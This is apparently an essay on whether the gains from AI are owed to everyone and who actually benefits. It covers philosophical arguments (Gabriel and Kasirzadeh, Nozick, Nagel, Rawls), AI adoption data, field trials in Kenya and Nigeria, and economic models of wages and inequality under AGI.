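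This exposes an ambiguity in the Central Claim about whether governments may enforce it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mostly write about moral claims and responsibilities, and they answer Nozick by noting that fairness can create a duty even if it would be wrong to enforce it. A company could meet such a duty through voluntary giving. But they also write that institutions which ignore people's claims are presumptively unjust, and the institutions most able to deliver a share to everyone, such as tax systems, rely on force. Anyone who wants to tax AI profits on the basis of the Central Claim has to show that this enforcement is permissible.

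### Whether justice stops at the border

Some philosophers, notably Thomas Nagel, accept redistribution within a country but reject strong duties to share wealth beyond it. Nagel thinks people must help anyone who faces starvation or early death from easily preventable disease. But in his view, demands for economic equality arise only among people who live under the same government, because that government forces them to obey its laws and does so in their name. These demands don't arise between a Kenyan and a Californian, even if they trade with each other, because no common government makes laws in the name of both.

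This view appeals partly because it lets countries live with the results of their own choices. Suppose two countries are equally rich, and everyone in both has enough. One spends heavily on AI research for thirty years while the other spends the money on longer holidays. If the first becomes three times richer, its citizens can reasonably ask why they should share the proceeds.

The Central Claim applies even where everyone's basic needs are met, so it would still give people in the second country something, whereas Nagel's view would not. But hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty, and on both views the rich must do much more for the poor. The dispute over borders will matter most once the worst poverty is gone. Until then, a government that cites Nagel as a reason to do nothing is ignoring his view that the rich must help people in extreme poverty.

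### What the arguments refute

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that inventors deserve a reward, but they reject a moral right to *exclusive* benefit. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration also protects the interests of authors and inventors. In their view, skill and effort may earn people more, those who contribute most to a technology can reasonably expect a larger return, and investors should have a reason to fund the next invention. This is compatible with the Central Claim because everyone can have a claim to something while some people have a claim to more.

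Few people defend a right to all the benefits. Even the Chamberlens' patients benefited from the forceps, and Nordhaus estimates that innovators have kept only about 2 per cent of the value they created. Nozick instead thinks owners may decide whom to deal with and on what terms, and he expects others to benefit a great deal from these dealings. Even if nobody has a right to all the benefits, it doesn't follow that owners must share them with people who can't pay.

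The more direct reply to Nozick appears only in a footnote. If someone owns a thing, everyone else must leave it alone. Why should one person be able to impose that obligation on the whole world, without anyone's consent, by making or claiming something? This is a serious problem for libertarians, and Nozick knew it. He wondered whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just wastes the juice. But it is a problem for everyone else too, including those who believe the earth belongs to humanity, because they have to explain how all of us came to own it.

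The five arguments make a strong case against complete freedom for owners, especially while people are dying because they lack things that would cost little to provide. But the arguments don't refute Nozick from his own premises. A reader who starts out convinced that only harm and broken agreements create enforceable duties can still believe that after finishing the paper.

### AI as part of the structure of society

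*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) draws a more demanding standard from Rawls. Rawls applied his principles to the *basic structure* of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions and how they fit together. To find fair principles, he imagined people choosing them without knowing what position in society they would occupy. He thought they would first protect basic liberties and real equality of opportunity, and then accept inequalities only if these made the worst-off as well off as possible. He called this last condition the *difference principle*.

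Himmelreich and Lim left open whether AI belongs to this structure. Gabriel thinks it increasingly does, because algorithms help decide who gets bail, welfare payments, housing and loans. These decisions profoundly affect people's lives and can widen inequality over time. For example, a lender may charge someone more for a loan because its software labels him a risk, and the higher charge makes him more likely to default.

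If the difference principle applies, the designers of an AI system should ask whether another design would do more for the worst-off, even if the current one would leave them slightly better off than before. Suppose again that two groups begin with incomes of 100 and 2, and that AI could bring them either to 1,000 and 3 or to 300 and 12. The difference principle favours the second outcome, because the poorer group has four times as much as in the first. The Central Claim might allow either, depending on whether an increase from 2 to 3 counts as a large enough benefit.

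Gabriel also argues that governments can't just let companies build whatever they like and redistribute the money later. Poor people who claim benefits leave more data behind, which officials can use to single them out for suspicion. A monthly payment doesn't undo the experience of being treated as a likely fraud. Designers have a chance to prevent such harm, but by the time taxes are collected it is too late to prevent it.

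But Rawls's theory was about a single society, and he declined to extend the difference principle to the whole world. The 2022 argument could therefore give the farmer a strong complaint against a welfare algorithm in her own country but no claim on a company in California. The Central Claim does apply across borders, though it requires much less.

### How much is owed

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that in a world like ours "something significant is owed to all". They say the amount depends on factors including how many people lack essentials, how much value the technology creates, who contributed to it, how unjust the background conditions are and whether others are already doing their part. They offer no formula for weighing these factors, and they describe their case as *pro tanto*, meaning other considerations could outweigh it.

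The five arguments may also support different ways of dividing the money. Suppose AI added $20 trillion a year to world output, and 1 per cent of this went into a fund for humanity. Divided equally among 8 billion people, the $200 billion would come to $25 each. For someone living on $3 a day, that is about eight days' income. If the whole fund went to the poorest tenth instead, each person would get $250, nearly three months' income. The human rights argument clearly supports giving the fund to the poorest, and the arguments from beneficence and luck probably do too. But most of the people who contributed to the tree of knowledge would then get nothing from the fund, so the idea that every contributor should get something back supports equal division.

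A fund of 10 per cent would ease this conflict, since it could pay everyone $25 and still have $1.8 trillion for the poor. The Central Claim does not determine whether the right figure is 1 per cent, 10 per cent or 40 per cent. A company that gave everyone on Earth a free chatbot could say it had honoured the claim, and critics who disagreed would have to argue that a chatbot is not a "significant" benefit.

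Only the argument from human rights gives a natural way to decide how much a person is owed, because it is based on what that person still lacks. The farmer on $3.60 a day couldn't afford an operation or secondary school fees. If her child needs both, we can work out what they cost and whether a given share of the gains from AI would cover them.

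## Do poor people and poor countries gain from AI so far?

A farmer living on $3 a day may have a strong claim to a share of AI's gains and still receive nothing. What poor people get from AI is a factual question. Critics argue that technology mainly amplifies existing advantages. If they are right, rich countries should use AI far more than poor ones, and the better-off should gain most wherever people use it. Optimists expect cheap AI to spread by itself, in which case use should be growing fast in poor countries and measurably helping people there.

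As of late 2026, AI is spreading almost everywhere, though less widely in poor countries. In randomised trials of AI in Kenya and Nigeria, schoolchildren learned more, patients' health did not measurably improve, and struggling business owners ended up worse off.

### Who uses AI

Microsoft regularly estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who have used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during a given period. It adjusts anonymised data on the use of its own software for differences in devices, internet access and population. The figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) for the period up to March, and from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), for April to June.

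| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio has hardly changed in a year. In the latest quarter, use grew by a slightly larger percentage in the South, though the difference is small enough to come from rounding. If the South keeps adding 0.8 percentage points a quarter, it will reach the North's present level in about four years. That delay is short by the standards of most earlier technologies, but AI can change a great deal in four years.

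These averages also imply that more than two-thirds of AI users live in the Global South, because about four-fifths of the world's working-age people do. But according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, fewer than one person in ten uses AI in some of the least developed countries of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, and the gap with the North widens sharply in countries where output per person is below $20,000 a year.

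Much of the gap exists because people lack things they need before they can use AI, such as internet access. About 90 per cent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 per cent in the South. If the South had the North's level of internet access, and its new internet users took up AI at the same rate as those already online there, about 21 per cent of Southerners would use AI. That would close nearly half of the gap measured in the first quarter of 2026. The assumption about uptake is generous, since people who are still offline are probably poorer and less educated than those who are online.

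Microsoft's measure also counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who uses it all day. Figures based on the amount of use show much larger differences between countries. In September 2025 Anthropic compared each country's share of the use of its Claude models with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was about 4.6 times its share of population, and Nigeria's was about a fifth, so the average working-age person in Singapore used Claude more than twenty times as much as the average working-age person in Nigeria. Claude is only one product, and not the one most people try first, so this comparison probably exaggerates the gap in overall AI use.

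None of these figures show who uses AI within a country. A software developer in Lagos and a herder in northern Nigeria both count towards Nigeria's average, but only the developer is likely to have an account. So growing use in poor countries is weaker evidence about poor people than it first appears.

### Where the chips are

Computing power for AI is spread much less evenly than AI use. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) sorts countries into three groups by the AI chips that large cloud companies keep there. The "Compute North" has the advanced chips needed to train leading models. The "Compute South" has older or weaker chips, more suitable for running finished models. The remaining countries are a "Compute Desert", with no public cloud chips for AI. Oxford researchers later found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries, The New York Times reported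 in June 2025.

A nurse in Kenya can use a model that runs in Ireland, so people living in a Compute Desert can still use AI. The location of the chips matters more for money and control. In *Position*, a paper on taxing AI use, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out that the countries with the chips have first access to them and legal authority over them, while other countries have to rent. The countries that host the chips and the leading AI companies are also best placed to tax the profits.

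The compute gap makes it harder for poor countries to get a substantial share of the profits from AI, and it leaves them dependent on foreign companies and governments that could cut off their access. It doesn't show that anyone is worse off than they would have been without AI, so it is weaker evidence against the promise if the promise is only that AI will leave no one worse off.

Most poor countries could not close this gap at a reasonable cost, and trying may not be worthwhile. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing countries can gain most from "small AI", meaning affordable systems for particular tasks, adapted to local languages and needs, and recommends this over building leading models. On this view, unreliable electricity and a shortage of skilled people hurt poor countries more than a lack of advanced chips.

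### How well AI works in other languages

AI used to work much worse for people who speak little English, and in some languages it still does. Microsoft's figures for Japanese show how quickly this can change. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 70 per cent of questions correctly in English and 50 per cent in Japanese on a standard test of general knowledge. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 85 per cent in English and 87 per cent in Japanese on a harder test. The share of people in Japan who use AI grew by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Microsoft thinks the better Japanese helped, though new government policies and a wider choice of products may have too.

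Japan is a rich country with plenty of written material for training AI, so its experience may not apply to languages with few books or websites. Developers often measure progress with a test that has the same questions in 14 languages. These include Swahili and Yoruba, but not Lao or Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi. The average score can also rise while one language lags far behind. Microsoft finds that people in Malawi and Laos use AI less than would be expected from the countries' incomes and internet access, and links this to language. Use in Laos has since grown by 31 per cent in less than a year, from a low base.

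Language can affect the price of AI as well as its quality. Irwin and colleagues note that models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens depending on the language. Developers usually charge by the token, so the same question can cost more in one language than in another.

The field trials took place in Kenya and Nigeria, where English is an official language and many people study and work in it. They therefore provide little evidence about how well AI works for people who speak only a language it handles badly.

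### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that best supports the structural critics, run in Kenya in 2023. The researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of small businesses, ranging from poultry farms to fast-food joints. They gave about half of the owners a WhatsApp adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was instructed to tailor its advice to small Kenyan firms. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could ask for more detail on any of them. The other owners received a business training guide, which hardly anyone used.

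The researchers then tracked sales and profits for two months. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But the researchers had planned in advance to compare owners who had been doing well before the trial with those who hadn't. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the later journal version, reports that owners in the lower half did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the adviser, while those in the upper half may have done over 15 per cent better.

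Weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that weaker owners tended to follow generic tips such as cutting prices or advertising more, while stronger owners picked ideas that suited their own business. One cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

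A generic tip, such as to lower prices, could do harm. Suppose a trader buys fish at 80 shillings each and sells them at 100. If she cuts her price to 90, her profit on each fish falls from 20 shillings to 10, and she has to sell twice as many to earn what she did before. Lower prices might still be good advice for a shop with large margins and few customers. Owners who used the adviser had to judge for themselves which kind of business they ran.

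This is close to what Toyama predicted when he argued that technology multiplies the abilities people already have. But the weaker owners lost money, whereas they would have gained a little if AI had only multiplied everyone's abilities.

The trial is weaker evidence about the very poor. The median owner was 26 and had a college degree, and an owner whose business does badly doesn't necessarily come from a poor household. The trial also used technology that is now more than three years old. A newer system could prompt the owner for her costs before suggesting a price cut, or use her accounts to warn her that the cut would lose money. The researchers suggest giving AI more information about each business. This could well help owners of weaker businesses most, but we would need another trial to find out.

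### An AI tutor in Nigerian schools

The results from a tutoring programme in Benin City, Nigeria, are more encouraging. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested it in nine state secondary schools in June and July 2024. Students aged about 15 stayed after school for up to two 90-minute sessions a week to practise English with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot. They worked in pairs at a computer. A teacher gave them an opening prompt telling the chatbot to act as a tutor and not just supply answers, then walked around to keep everyone on task.

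The researchers chose participants at random from the students who had volunteered. After six weeks, those with a place in the programme scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those without one. That would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 59 per cent of it. The students with a place also did better in the school's ordinary end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had, so they hadn't just learned to pass the researchers' test. De Simone and colleagues compare these results with a review of education trials in poorer countries, in which the median programme raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations.

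Students at every level gained, but stronger students gained more than weaker ones, and students from better-off homes gained more than those from poorer homes. De Simone and colleagues report that, for many of the poorer students, the programme was one of their first chances to use a computer. Girls gained more than boys, though this may reflect a single girls' school in the sample that had been doing badly before the programme.

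The first of two reasons for caution is that many students never took the final test. Only 422 of the 657 students given places and 337 of the 671 refused places sat it. If the students who missed the test differed between the two groups, the result could be too high or too low. The better marks in the school exam don't fully remove this worry.

The second is that the other students got nothing in place of the sessions. A student who attended all twelve had 18 extra hours of supervised English, and some of the gain would probably have come from any well-run after-school class. The trial shows that the whole programme worked, but not how much the chatbot added. This may not matter much for policy, because the programme was cheap and Nigeria doesn't have enough teachers to give everyone small classes. But a student with a chatbot and no teacher, timetable or computer room might learn much less.

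Some other trials suggest that how students use AI matters a great deal. De Simone and colleagues cite a study in Ghana in which students who used an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week made large gains, and another in Türkiye in which AI could harm students' long-term learning if they relied on it too heavily.

### A second opinion in the clinic

AI advice could be especially valuable in clinics without doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers with three years' training do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere.

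Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built an AI assistant that checks clinical officers' notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. In the assistant's first evaluation, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), doctors who reviewed the records judged that clinicians with the assistant made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. Every clinician who answered a survey said the assistant had improved their care.

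A larger trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tracked what happened to patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the assistant, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts again rated the notes and treatment plans better with AI. But treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, treatment failure was estimated to be slightly less likely with AI, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

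The assistant may still have helped. Treatment rarely failed in either group, which made an improvement hard to detect. The researchers' best estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The AI cost 4 cents a patient, or $40 per 1,000, so if that estimate is right, preventing one failure costs about $8 in AI fees. Clinics would also have to pay for training and for the software around the model. If the true effect is zero, the assistant isn't worth buying even at 4 cents a patient.

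Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings from the trial and rated 92 per cent as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of those cases, and the experts thought the clinicians' response was justified in 28 per cent. Better training or better presentation of the warnings might therefore help more than a more capable model.

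*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem in Kano, Nigeria. In the study, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and revised it after reading an AI system's comments. A doctor saw every patient separately and provided the treatment, so no patient depended on the AI's advice. The doctor then compared the two plans without knowing which was which.

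The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed that, with AI advice, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They were no better at finding the patients who had these illnesses.

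On tests and prescriptions, the AI's suggestions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. Like the weaker business owners in Kenya, they had trouble telling good advice from bad. People who need a second opinion because they lack training may not know when that opinion is wrong.

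In both clinical trials, AI looked better to people who read the notes than to people who checked what happened in the clinic. This is a reason to distrust glowing reports of AI in poor countries that rely on written records or user satisfaction. Health workers can use AI to write a more convincing plan and still miss a symptom they never asked about.

### Why beginners gained more in offices

The uneven results in Kenya and Nigeria are surprising because the weakest workers gained most in some well-known office experiments. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes two of them. Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals. Those who could use ChatGPT finished in 40 per cent less time, and graders rated their work 18 per cent better. People who had written badly without it improved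 most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at one firm. AI suggestions helped them solve 15 per cent more problems an hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and sometimes gave slightly worse answers.

One explanation is that these workers lived in richer places, with reliable electricity, good managers and more schooling. But a newer experiment in China points to the type of work instead. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomised trial among customer-service agents at the e-commerce company Alibaba. The effects again differed between agents, in a way that suggests AI can narrow performance gaps. When top agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each customer's chat, and more of their customers had to get in touch again within ten minutes.

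A support agent can often paste in a suggested reply with few changes, and soon learns from the customer if it didn't work. The AI is in effect passing on what good agents already know. The owner of a car wash in Kenya has no such script, and she has to decide which problem to work on, choose among several plausible answers and wait weeks to see whether her profits rise. If this explanation is right, poor people would gain a lot from AI on well-defined tasks, such as writing a letter to a landlord or translating a form, and less when they have to decide what to do.

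It doesn't explain everything, because the stronger students in Benin City gained more even though learning English is fairly well defined. They may have been better at asking questions, or more used to computers.

More poor people also work for themselves than in call centres. A street trader or small farmer makes her own decisions about prices, stock and debts, with no manager to stop a bad one. So the tasks on which AI narrows gaps are common in jobs that many poor people don't have.

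### What happened with earlier technologies

Economic history suggests that a technology can reach every country without closing the income gap between them. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied the spread of 25 technologies over two centuries, from textile machinery to the internet. They distinguished how long a technology takes to arrive in a country from how intensively people use it once it is there. For example, the telephone has arrived in a country that has a single line, even though hardly anyone there can make a call.

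Comin and Mestieri found that new technologies have reached poor countries faster over time, with delays falling from many decades for the technologies of the early industrial age to only a few years for the internet. But poor countries have fallen further behind rich ones in how much they use each new technology. They estimate that differences in arrival times explain much of the divergence in incomes during the nineteenth century, and that differences in how much countries used the technologies explain the divergence during the twentieth.

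AI has followed this pattern so far. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Kenyan shopkeepers were getting advice from it on WhatsApp before the end of the year, so a delay that once lasted decades has almost disappeared. But people in poor countries use AI much less, and Anthropic's figures suggest that the gap is larger in how much people use it than in how many people use it. Cheap AI does arrive quickly, as optimists say, but Comin and Mestieri's results show why its arrival might not raise incomes much.

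Mobile phones are one of the best examples of a technology that helped poor people. In *The Digital Provide* (2007), Robert Jensen studied fishermen in Kerala, in southern India, as phone coverage spread along the coast between 1997 and 2001. Before they had phones, most fishermen sold their catch on their home beach. On some mornings they had more fish than buyers and threw the surplus away, while buyers a few miles along the coast went without. Once they could phone ahead from their boats, they landed where the price was best. The waste disappeared, their profits rose by about 8 per cent and customers paid about 4 per cent less. Even fishermen without phones earned more, because the whole market worked better.

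The Indian case supports the view that useful technology can spread by itself, because nobody needed to reform society first. It also helps explain why the Kenyan business adviser did less good. A fisherman can easily act on a price because he knows that a higher one is better, whereas a list of five business ideas is only useful to someone who can tell which of them will work. Anyone who can talk can also use a phone, in any language the person at the other end understands, which is not yet true of chatbots.

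The history of HIV drugs shows how long people can wait for something that is cheap to make. In 1996 doctors in rich countries began using drug combinations that turned HIV from a usually fatal illness into a manageable one. In his January 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush said that more than four million people in Africa needed treatment immediately and only 50,000 were getting it. By then the yearly cost had fallen from $12,000 to under $300, largely because Indian manufacturers had begun selling cheap copies. But $300 was still most of a year's income for someone living on a dollar a day.

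Most of those patients got treatment only after rich countries agreed to pay for it, through the American programme PEPFAR and the international Global Fund. At the end of 2024, UNAIDS counted more than 31 million people on treatment worldwide. South Africa's government was also an obstacle, because it doubted the science and held back the drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this had led to more than 330,000 deaths.

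The history of HIV drugs suggests that poor people may not benefit from AI just because it is cheap to copy. The drugs were cheap to copy too, but patents kept their price high for years, and after it fell, people still needed clinics, donors and a government willing to act. Open-weight models could lower the price of AI, as Indian manufacturers did for HIV drugs, but that would solve only the problem of price.

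### Why AGI might not follow the same pattern

The trials tested AI as an adviser to people who still had to do the work. In Kenya and Kano, the results depended on whether those people could tell good advice from bad. An AGI that could itself set a trader's prices or examine a patient would supply the judgement that some users lacked. The weakest users might then gain most, as new call-centre workers did.

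AGI would do less about missing internet connections and medicines. People who rely on it to make their decisions would also find it harder to notice when it served someone else's interests. The Kenyan owners could at least ignore the adviser, and some would have been better off if they had.

History may be an even weaker guide. Phones and medicines made people more productive or kept them alive to work, and poor countries gained partly because rich ones wanted what their workers produced. A student in Benin City who learns better English from a chatbot gains a skill that employers pay for today, but they may stop paying for it if the chatbot can do the whole job.

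## What happens to incomes and political power if human labour is no longer needed?

New machines have put people out of work before, but those people could usually find other paid work. Power looms ruined hand weavers, yet the mills needed people to run and repair the looms and keep the accounts. If AI and robots could do every job more cheaply than people, they would do the new jobs too.

Work gives most people an income and political leverage beyond the threat of a strike. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated, and a general who needs soldiers has to consider whether they will obey. If nobody needed human work, people without savings would lose their income and much of their power to demand a replacement for it.

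AGI alone might not make human labour unnecessary, because it covers cognitive work, and people would still have to lay bricks and wash patients. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) suggests that automating manual work may take longer than automating cognitive work, so manual workers could gain for a while at the expense of office workers. That would favour many of the world's poor, at least until robots could do the same work or displaced office workers began competing for it.

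### How workers can lose in a richer economy

Imagine an economy of 100 people that produces 100 units of goods and services a year. Part of the income from this output goes to workers (the labour share), and the rest goes to people who own assets such as factories, land and computer chips (the capital share). Suppose the labour share is 60 per cent and everyone earns the same wage. Each person earns 0.6 units a year, and anyone who owns no capital lives on that.

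Now AI triples output to 300, but the labour share falls to 10 per cent. Wages add up to 30, so each person earns 0.3, and a person without capital has lost half her income. For her to break even, output would have to grow sixfold, because 10 per cent of 600 is the 60 that workers shared at the start. If the labour share fell only to 30 per cent, output would have to double, and tripling it would raise her income to 0.9.

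People who own capital fare very differently. If ownership matched the World Inequality Lab's figures for world wealth, the richest tenth would own three-quarters of the capital and the poorest half would own 2 per cent.

| Person | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with no capital | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average for the poorest half | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Average for the next 40 people | 0.83 | 1.85 |
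| Average for the richest tenth | 3.60 | 20.55 |
| Anyone, if all 100 owned equal amounts of capital | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The poorest half lose about a third of their income, while the richest tenth get nearly six times as much as before. To break even, a person needs to own only about an eighth of an equal share of the capital, but people in the poorest half own on average a twenty-fifth of an equal share.

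The owners could easily cover these losses, since the poorest half lose about 10 units in total and the richest tenth gain about 170. But they would have little reason to do so once they no longer needed the workers.

### Would wages collapse?

Nobody knows how far the labour share would fall, so economists have built models to work out what it depends on. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat all work as a collection of small tasks, some of which take a machine far more computing power than others. In their model, machines gradually become able to do harder tasks. The model also assumes that the economy needs every kind of task and can't easily make up for a shortage of one by doing more of another.

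In this model, wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to how fast new machines are built. Suppose one machine does as much as one worker, and there are four machines for every worker, so people supply a fifth of the economy's working capacity. If machines can do 70 per cent of the tasks, the other 30 per cent need people. Workers are then scarce, so employers compete for them and wages are high.

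If machines can then do 90 per cent of the tasks, only a tenth of the work needs people. Half of the workers do tasks a machine could do, and no employer will pay them more than the machine would cost. Because any worker can take any job in the model, everyone's wage drops to that level. Workers become scarce again only if the economy builds many more machines. With nineteen machines for every worker, people supply a twentieth of the capacity, but a tenth of the work still needs them.

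Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | Everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
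| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year while wages stay flat. With the starting values Korinek and Suh chose, wages collapse to a little over a third of their original level. These numbers illustrate how the model works and aren't forecasts.

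Small changes to the assumptions can greatly change predicted wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even when some tasks always need people, because the economy can't keep building machines fast enough. But wages could keep growing if a society reserved enough jobs, such as those of judges and priests, for people even though machines could do them.

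In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a seemingly more cheerful conclusion. He assumes that AGI can do any work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on, though people may still do some other work, such as hospitality or live performance. A worker can then earn about as much as the computing needed to replace her is worth. If the computing needed to do an accountant's job could otherwise produce $20,000 worth of goods a year, the accountant can earn about $20,000 a year.

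A worker's wage stays flat while the rest of the economy grows, so labour's share of income heads towards zero. Yet Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could otherwise set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. In a competitive market, employers would therefore have to pay them at least what they could earn there.

This argument depends on people being able to leave the AGI economy. Farmers who wanted to live without AGI would need land, and many rent theirs. If a data-centre company outbid them, they would have nowhere to farm. Restrepo admits that the argument fails when other resources are scarce, though he expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy too. The guarantee also covers workers only as a group, so some could end up much worse off.

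Even for the group, Restrepo's result may not rule out a large fall from today's wages. Restrepo compares a world with AGI to one with no automation, and Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that workers now live in between. They already benefit from machines that make their labour more valuable, and could lose those benefits once machines can work without them. This is consistent with Korinek and Suh's model, in which the wage after full automation is exactly what it would be if machines could do nothing at all, well below the wage in a partly automated economy like ours.

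Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption that workers will get what their work is worth. If the owners of AI turned their wealth into overwhelming political power, they could change the rules that determine how people are paid.

Labour's share of income could depend heavily on robotics. Walking over rough ground is easy for people but takes a machine a great deal of computing, an example of Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) alters Restrepo's model so that some essential physical tasks remain extremely expensive, or impossible, to automate. In the altered model, labour's share settles above zero.

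Growiec and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. As long as people do some essential work that AI can't, the labour share recovers in the long run, because human work becomes the scarce input. Once AI can do all essential work, the labour share falls to zero, and so does AI software's share. Software can quickly expand to use all the available chips and robots, so hardware becomes scarce and its owners eventually collect nearly all the income. An AI company that rents its chips could therefore lose out to the firm that owns them.

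### Would inequality keep growing?

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to increase from one generation to the next, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future.

They argue that capital accumulation partly corrected itself in the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich bought more hammers, each hammer earned less and the workers who could use them earned more. If robots can swing the hammers, an owner can keep adding both robots and hammers, and the return needn't fall.

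If human labour were no longer needed, incomes would depend on who owns capital, which is distributed far more unequally than income is now. On the Gini scale, 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. American incomes before redistribution score 0.42, wealth scores 0.75, and holdings of shares in public companies score over 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Much of what the poorer half own is housing, such as a modest house in Kansas City, which would contribute nothing to an economy of robot factories.

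The gap between the richest people and everyone else could keep widening even after automation is complete. Suppose the richest people's capital grows by 20 per cent a year and everyone else's by 15 per cent. The ratio between them would double about every 16 years, and there would be no rise in wages to slow it down. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning higher returns, partly because many of the fastest-growing companies are private and small savers can't buy shares in them. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. They conclude that, unless the rich become extraordinarily generous, little besides a steep worldwide tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme.

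The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that those who expect labour's share of income to fall to zero jump to an extreme case. For that to happen, either people must have no advantage left in any task, or capital must keep growing faster than labour income forever. The second is possible only if investors keep earning enough to make saving worthwhile, however much capital already exists. Shortages of land or energy could prevent this, and so could technical progress, because a chip that is out of date in two years has to earn back its cost quickly.

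Albrecht finds it plausible that the capital share will rise to 60 or 70 per cent and then stop. Workers would still matter in that range, and he thinks taxing capital would hurt them by reducing the investment that makes them productive.

This disagreement matters a great deal to someone without capital. In the economy of 100 people, if the capital share rises to 70 per cent, she is better off once output has more than doubled. If it rises to 90 per cent, she is better off only once output has grown more than sixfold. Albrecht is right that nothing forces the labour share to zero, but a smaller fall could still ruin people who have nothing else to live on, and his argument gives no reason to think the share will stop at 30 per cent rather than 10.

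### Countries that grew by selling cheap labour

South Korea, Taiwan and later China caught up in the way Patel described to Amodei, by combining foreign capital with underused labour. Bangladesh has done something similar with clothing. A company that wants to make shirts cheaply brings sewing machines to a place with low wages. The seamstresses earn more than they did on the farm, local managers learn the trade, and some of them start their own firms.

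Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that AI could close this route. If robots sew the shirts, low wages are no longer a reason to build the factory in Dhaka. Companies could build it near their customers instead, or wherever electricity is cheapest. As Trammell and Patel explain the argument, each country's income would then depend roughly on how much capital it started with.

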